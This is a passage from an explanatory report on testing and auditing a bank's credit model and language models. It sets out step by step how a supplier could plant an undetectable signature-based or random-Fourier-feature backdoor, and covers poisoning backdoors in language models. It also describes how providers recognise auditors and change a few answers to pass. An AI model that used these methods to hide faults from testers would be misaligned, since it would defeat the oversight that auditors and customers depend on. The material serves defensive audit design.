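| *FailureScope* | Each of 17 models in turn | 0.88, using the most similar model |
| Xiao and colleagues | The model Phi-3-mini | 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a predictor trained on that model |
| Xiao and colleagues | A set of trivia questions | 0.90, the same as for a predictor trained on that set |
| *Beyond Scores* | A different maths test | 0.77 to 0.86 on average |

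These averages hide some failures. A related method in *FailureScope* scored 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini but 0.51 for Yi-34B, little better than guessing, probably because there was less data on older open models. The predictor built by Xiao and colleagues ranked the trivia answers well, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting them with 5% of the new data reduced the average error to 3.1 points. The predictor used each reply as well as the question, and was less accurate without the reply. *Beyond Scores* only covered transfer from one maths test to another, so it provides little evidence about transfer from maths to customer messages.

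Asking a model to predict its own failures is less promising. *RPRA* (2026) reports that small models given no examples typically did no better than chance. Xiao and colleagues found that, even after training, a model generally predicted its own success no better than an unrelated model did. Testers who can read a model's internal activations have a better option. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations recorded before the model began to answer. Classifiers trained on trivia also worked on other sets of knowledge questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found similar signals for maths and coding, and the difficulty they reflected differed from people's judgements of difficulty.

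Smaller models from the same family as the deployed model can also suggest where it might fail. *CritICL* (2026) found that small and large models from the same family made similar kinds of mistakes on maths problems.

A high AUC may only mean that the predictor separates hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one task nine times out of ten and another only once in ten. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUC is 0.50, because it gives every run the same risk. Early in a run, real monitors had a within-task AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55, while stopping runs early became worthwhile only at about 0.84 to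 0.93.

Recognising hard messages is useful for choosing which messages to test, but much less useful for deciding whether to interrupt the model while it is handling one. Ordinary difficulty may also be a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker might get an undeserved refund with a message that looks easy.

### What the bank can keep from the credit exercise

The bank can still agree on the attacker's goal and the failure criterion in advance, check slices on new data, and confirm every lead on the deployed system. The criterion must now include a failure rate and a number of runs, such as an undeserved refund in at least 2 of 50 attempts. The testers should also record the exact prompt, settings and model version, because a later version may behave differently.

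Residual analysis applies best to language models, provided that people check the grader. Sensitivity analysis can compare different wordings, but partial dependence has no obvious equivalent because wordings have no natural order or scale. Surrogates are more useful for choosing what to test than for explaining the model, since a small set of readable rules is unlikely to reproduce its written replies.

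The biggest loss with language models is the guarantee from monotonic constraints, which let the testers rule out every smaller payment after a single refusal. After a language model refuses a request, a different wording may still succeed, and so may the same wording on another run.

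## What a test that finds nothing can and cannot show

If the bank's testers use all 50,000 of their queries without finding a vulnerability, how much they can conclude depends mainly on how they chose the queries and whether somebody has tried to hide a fault.

### How many probes a rare fault takes

If a fault affects a share e of the inputs that a tester draws from, the chance that n independent random probes all miss it is

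(1 − e)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction e of inputs, a tester needs about 3/e random probes. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 probes. With 10,000 probes, the tester would miss it 37% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if n probes find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than about 3/n of the inputs. If the payment trick gets none of the plan's 500 refused customers approved, it could still work for up to 0.6% of such customers. If the bank refuses 20,000 of them a year, that is up to 120 people.

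The formula counts only independent probes. If the testers send 30 altered versions of each refused customer, they make 15,000 queries but still sample only 500 customers.

A test that finds nothing also covers only the distribution the tester drew from. The hidden trigger described earlier, an age of 0 with 99 years at the current address, matches no real customer, so 30,000 real records would never set it off. Hall's million random records all lay on one line, so they could not have exposed most faults.

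Testers can improve their chance of finding a fault by probing where they expect failures. Suppose a fault affects one customer in 10,000, and all of those customers belong to an error slice that contains 1% of customers. Within the slice the fault affects one customer in 100, so about 300 random probes there have a 95% chance of finding it. If the testers instead probe a slice that contains none of the affected customers, they won't find the fault however many probes they use.

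To estimate from guided probes how common a failure is in ordinary use, testers can use importance sampling, which gives each failure the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p is how often the input occurs in ordinary use and q is how often the search picks it. In the example, the search picks customers in the slice 100 times as often as they occur, so each failure has a weight of 0.01. If 1% of the probes fail, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

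It is hard to know where to look for failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that these methods need many examples of failure to learn where failures occur. A surrogate can help, but according to *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026), most of the queries used to train one are likely to fall outside the failure region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) says that general-purpose algorithms can dangerously underestimate the probability of failure. This could happen if the search found one group of failures and missed another.

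*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies guided sampling to language models, mixes in some ordinary samples as a precaution. If the bank's testers sent half their probes to the suspect slice and half to random customers, they would need about 600 probes to find a fault inside the slice and about 60,000, twice as many as without guidance, to find one elsewhere.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

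This arithmetic assumes that nobody has hidden the fault. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an outside company hired to train a bank's loan model could add a backdoor that the bank could not find by querying the model. The backdoor would get any application approved after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

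Their first construction uses digital signatures. A secret key produces a signature for any message, and a public key checks whether a signature is valid. The company would do the following:

1. Divide each application into its main details, m, and details that hardly matter, z.
2. Add a check to the model for whether z is a valid signature of m.
3. Return the normal prediction if the signature is invalid, and an approval if it is valid.
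4. Use the secret key to calculate the right z for anyone who pays for an approval.

The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, exist. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, nobody without the secret key can find, in any realistic time, even one application on which the original and backdoored models differ. Residual analysis, sensitivity analysis and surrogate training would give the same results for both. If a random z had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing the check, 50,000 queries would have about a 1 in 7 × 10³³ chance of triggering the backdoor.

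A signature has to fit into inputs that the customer controls. In the credit model, six payments of up to NT$99,999 can hold about 100 bits of information, while a common kind of signature takes 512 bits. But testers who see only predictions could miss a much shorter secret code hidden in the payments, because a 40-bit code would take about a trillion random guesses to find.

A tester who reads the model might notice a signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to conceal. Their second construction defeats even that tester. It applies to models built on random Fourier features, which multiply the inputs by random weights gᵢ, take cosines, and learn only the weights wᵢ that combine the results:

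h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The dishonest trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to x shifts every gᵢ·x by a whole number plus about one half, which flips the sign of every cosine and so reverses the decision. To distinguish these weights from honest ones, someone would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) that underlie post-quantum cryptography. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it.

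A model that resists every small change to its input and a model in which every input has an adversarial example can give the same result on any efficient test, even one with full access to the weights.

The strongest results so far apply to limited kinds of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof that backdoors can be hidden from testers with full access covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, so it doesn't cover the bank's boosted trees. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports that parts of the construction are harder to build than the theory suggests. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger models by scrambling their code with a cryptographic technique that is still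 impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that a tester could not detect even with unlimited computing power.

An attacker who can only poison the training labels has much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn a secret trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

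The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. For the bank, the result limits what an employee who relabels records can do, but not what a supplier who writes the model's code can do.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. It starts with a program that adds numbers on a clock face with n hours but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To calculate x + y, the defender picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three replies are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. If the defender repeats this with 101 random values of u and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%. An attacker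 gains nothing by corrupting the program's answer to x + y, because the defender never asks for it directly.

A similar method works for a prediction model if the true outcomes are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple rules such as shallow decision trees. The defender calculates one customer's prediction from the model's answers about other, randomly chosen customers. An attacker can't corrupt many of those answers without visibly reducing the model's accuracy. The defender doesn't need to trust the model or see its code, but the bank would need evidence that loan default is close to one of these forms.

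*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies defences against backdoors that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With realistic computing power, defending against these backdoors is easier than learning the task from scratch, but it is impossible for kinds of model complex enough that their workings can be hidden.

Simpler defences are less reliable. One, analysed in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022), averages predictions over noisy copies of an input. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to need a bigger change. Further training may also fail, because an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that gradient training leaves it unchanged.

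The bank's safest option is to train the model itself, using code it has read, its own data and random numbers it has generated. A supplier could instead provide a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program. That proof would have to cover the random numbers, because the second construction tampers only with them.

### Systems that answer testers differently

A company can also pass a test by recognising the tester. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets regulators search for fraudulent adverts. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were using, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent adverts it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

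Very few false answers can be enough. Suppose an auditor compares a model's approval rates for two groups and allows a gap of ε. If the true gap is d and the smaller group in the audit has n_min people, the company has to change at least

(d − ε) × n_min

answers. To hide one percentage point of excess gap in an audit of 400 people, 200 in each group, it needs to change only two. The auditor can include some cases whose real answers it already knows, called canaries. But with five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, it would catch the company only 2% of the time.

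*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only one interface and nothing to compare it with can't detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The audit then certifies the interface rather than the service that customers use.

One defence is to compare the answers with true outcomes that the company doesn't know the auditor has. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that public data can't prevent manipulation, because the company can choose answers that look both fair and accurate on that data. With private data, the auditor can flag a company whose answers contain too many errors. In experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on how many errors the auditor tolerated.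 Larger audits of up to 5,000 cases eliminated the concealment for an easy task, recognising smiles, but not for the others. On harder tasks even an honest company's model makes many errors, so a dishonest company can conceal more. Predicting credit default is one of these tasks, and the models that Godinot and colleagues trained for it were wrong about 18% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues instead hide from the company which answers the auditor will use. The company first commits to answers for a large set of cases. The auditor then reads some of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from seeing which ones. They tested this on the same credit-card default data as the bank's model, where predicted default rates for men and women differed by 2.8 percentage points. In the test, the company wanted to hide half of this gap.

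| | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the company answers | 6,750 | 13,500 |
| Cases the auditor uses | 6,750 | 6,750 |
| Answers the company changes | 38 | 152 |
| Chance of detection with 50 canaries | 20.2% | 36.4% |

The improvement may be smaller in practice. The company makes 152 changes to remove the gap entirely because it can't be sure which cases the auditor will draw. A company willing to accept about an even chance of failing could change only 76 answers. It would then alter the same share of its answers as in the ordinary audit, so the chance of detection would fall back to about 20%. The protocol also requires the company's cooperation and a representative set of cases.

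Auditors can be dishonest too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses the case where a company colludes with one of several auditors. In its method, the honest auditors check each new report against earlier reports from the same auditor.

The bank's plan has a version of this problem. Before testing the copy, the team checks that it matches the live system on 200 past requests. Even if all 200 match, the two could disagree on up to 1.5% of requests, and a dishonest supplier could have stored the right answers to old requests. New requests sent through the ordinary customer channel are harder for the supplier to recognise. A company can also switch models after an audit, as *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes, so the bank should record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file and check the file against it later.

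### Whether query access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model must guess which inputs matter. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault. Access to the model's internals lets auditors run stronger attacks and look for the causes of bad behaviour. If they also have the training data, documentation and code, they can trace problems to the developers' decisions.

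Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least query access. An auditor can attribute a bad reply directly to the system, whereas a suspicious line in the code or data may have no effect. Query tests are also cheaper, expose fewer trade secrets, still work after a company changes how it trains its model, and can cover situations that haven't arisen yet. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access.

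The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur want a standard test that regulators can repeat across many companies, while Casper and colleagues want a thorough examination of one system. Both approaches help with the blank repayment status. XGBoost stores a direction for missing values at every split, so a tester with the model file could see where blanks go without querying the model. The tester would still need to query the complete system to find out whether a blank ever reaches the model.

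### Faults outside the model

A bank can have a sound model and still be easy to attack. The three tools test only the model's predictions, so they can miss faults in the software, data flows and permissions around it.

| Where the fault is | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | An altered library returns correct predictions but sends customers' records to an outsider | Check packages against the publisher's fingerprints and monitor outgoing connections |
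| Data pipeline | A program copies August's repayment status into September's field | Compare a sample of the model's inputs with the payment ledger |
| Access controls | An employee raises the cutoff from 30% to 60%, or changes decisions after the model has made them | Review permissions, require a second person's approval and log every change |

Residual analysis might detect the pipeline fault, because predictions based on the wrong month should fit the outcomes less well. It would not show that the pipeline was the cause. The other two faults could leave every prediction unchanged.

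### What formal verification proves

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a property for every input in a defined range. The tester states which inputs to consider and what must be true of the outputs. A verification program then returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time. The bank could usefully check that blanking a repayment status never lowers the predicted risk. A proof would rule out exceptions for every possible record, which a clean test on 500 customers cannot do.

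A verifier can only prove properties of the model's behaviour, such as that a prediction stays within a range or never falls when an input rises, so it can't prove that a customer will repay.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems set for 13 verification tools. These are some of them:

| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
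|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone remains stable |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Small changes have limited effects; the prediction moves in the right direction; the output stays in range |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the class |

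Difficulty depends on the property as well as the network's size, since a property that lets one pixel vary covers far fewer cases than one that lets them all vary. The networks in the transformer problem had to be unusually small, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

For tree ensembles, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that checking robustness is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), existing tools can fail on large ensembles, but smaller ensembles with shallower trees are easier to check. The bank's model has only 62 trees. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) could usually search ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half.

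They looked for "glitches", where a small rise in one input changes the output sharply and a further small rise changes it back. For example, a university's model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. They found glitches in almost every model they examined, including a breast cancer model whose behaviour three oncologists confirmed was anomalous. The bank's monotonic constraints rule out glitches in the constrained inputs, but the model could still treat blanks oddly.

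A counterexample may describe a customer who could never exist, so the tester has to include the rules for feasible inputs in the property being tested. It also helps to know how widespread a failure is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions of the input space in which changing chosen inputs can flip the decision.

Proofs have practical weaknesses too. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a cutoff can differ on the real system. Verifiers can also contain errors. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one.

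Verification can also partly protect against undetectable backdoors. A verifier would probably run out of time on the signature backdoor, because finding a counterexample would require forging a signature. But if an efficient check can prove a property for every honestly trained model of some type, any model of that type with a hidden violation of the property would fail the check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* proposes training ensembles so that their robustness can be verified efficiently. A bank that buys its models could require suppliers to use a type like this, and reject any model that the verifier doesn't prove robust.
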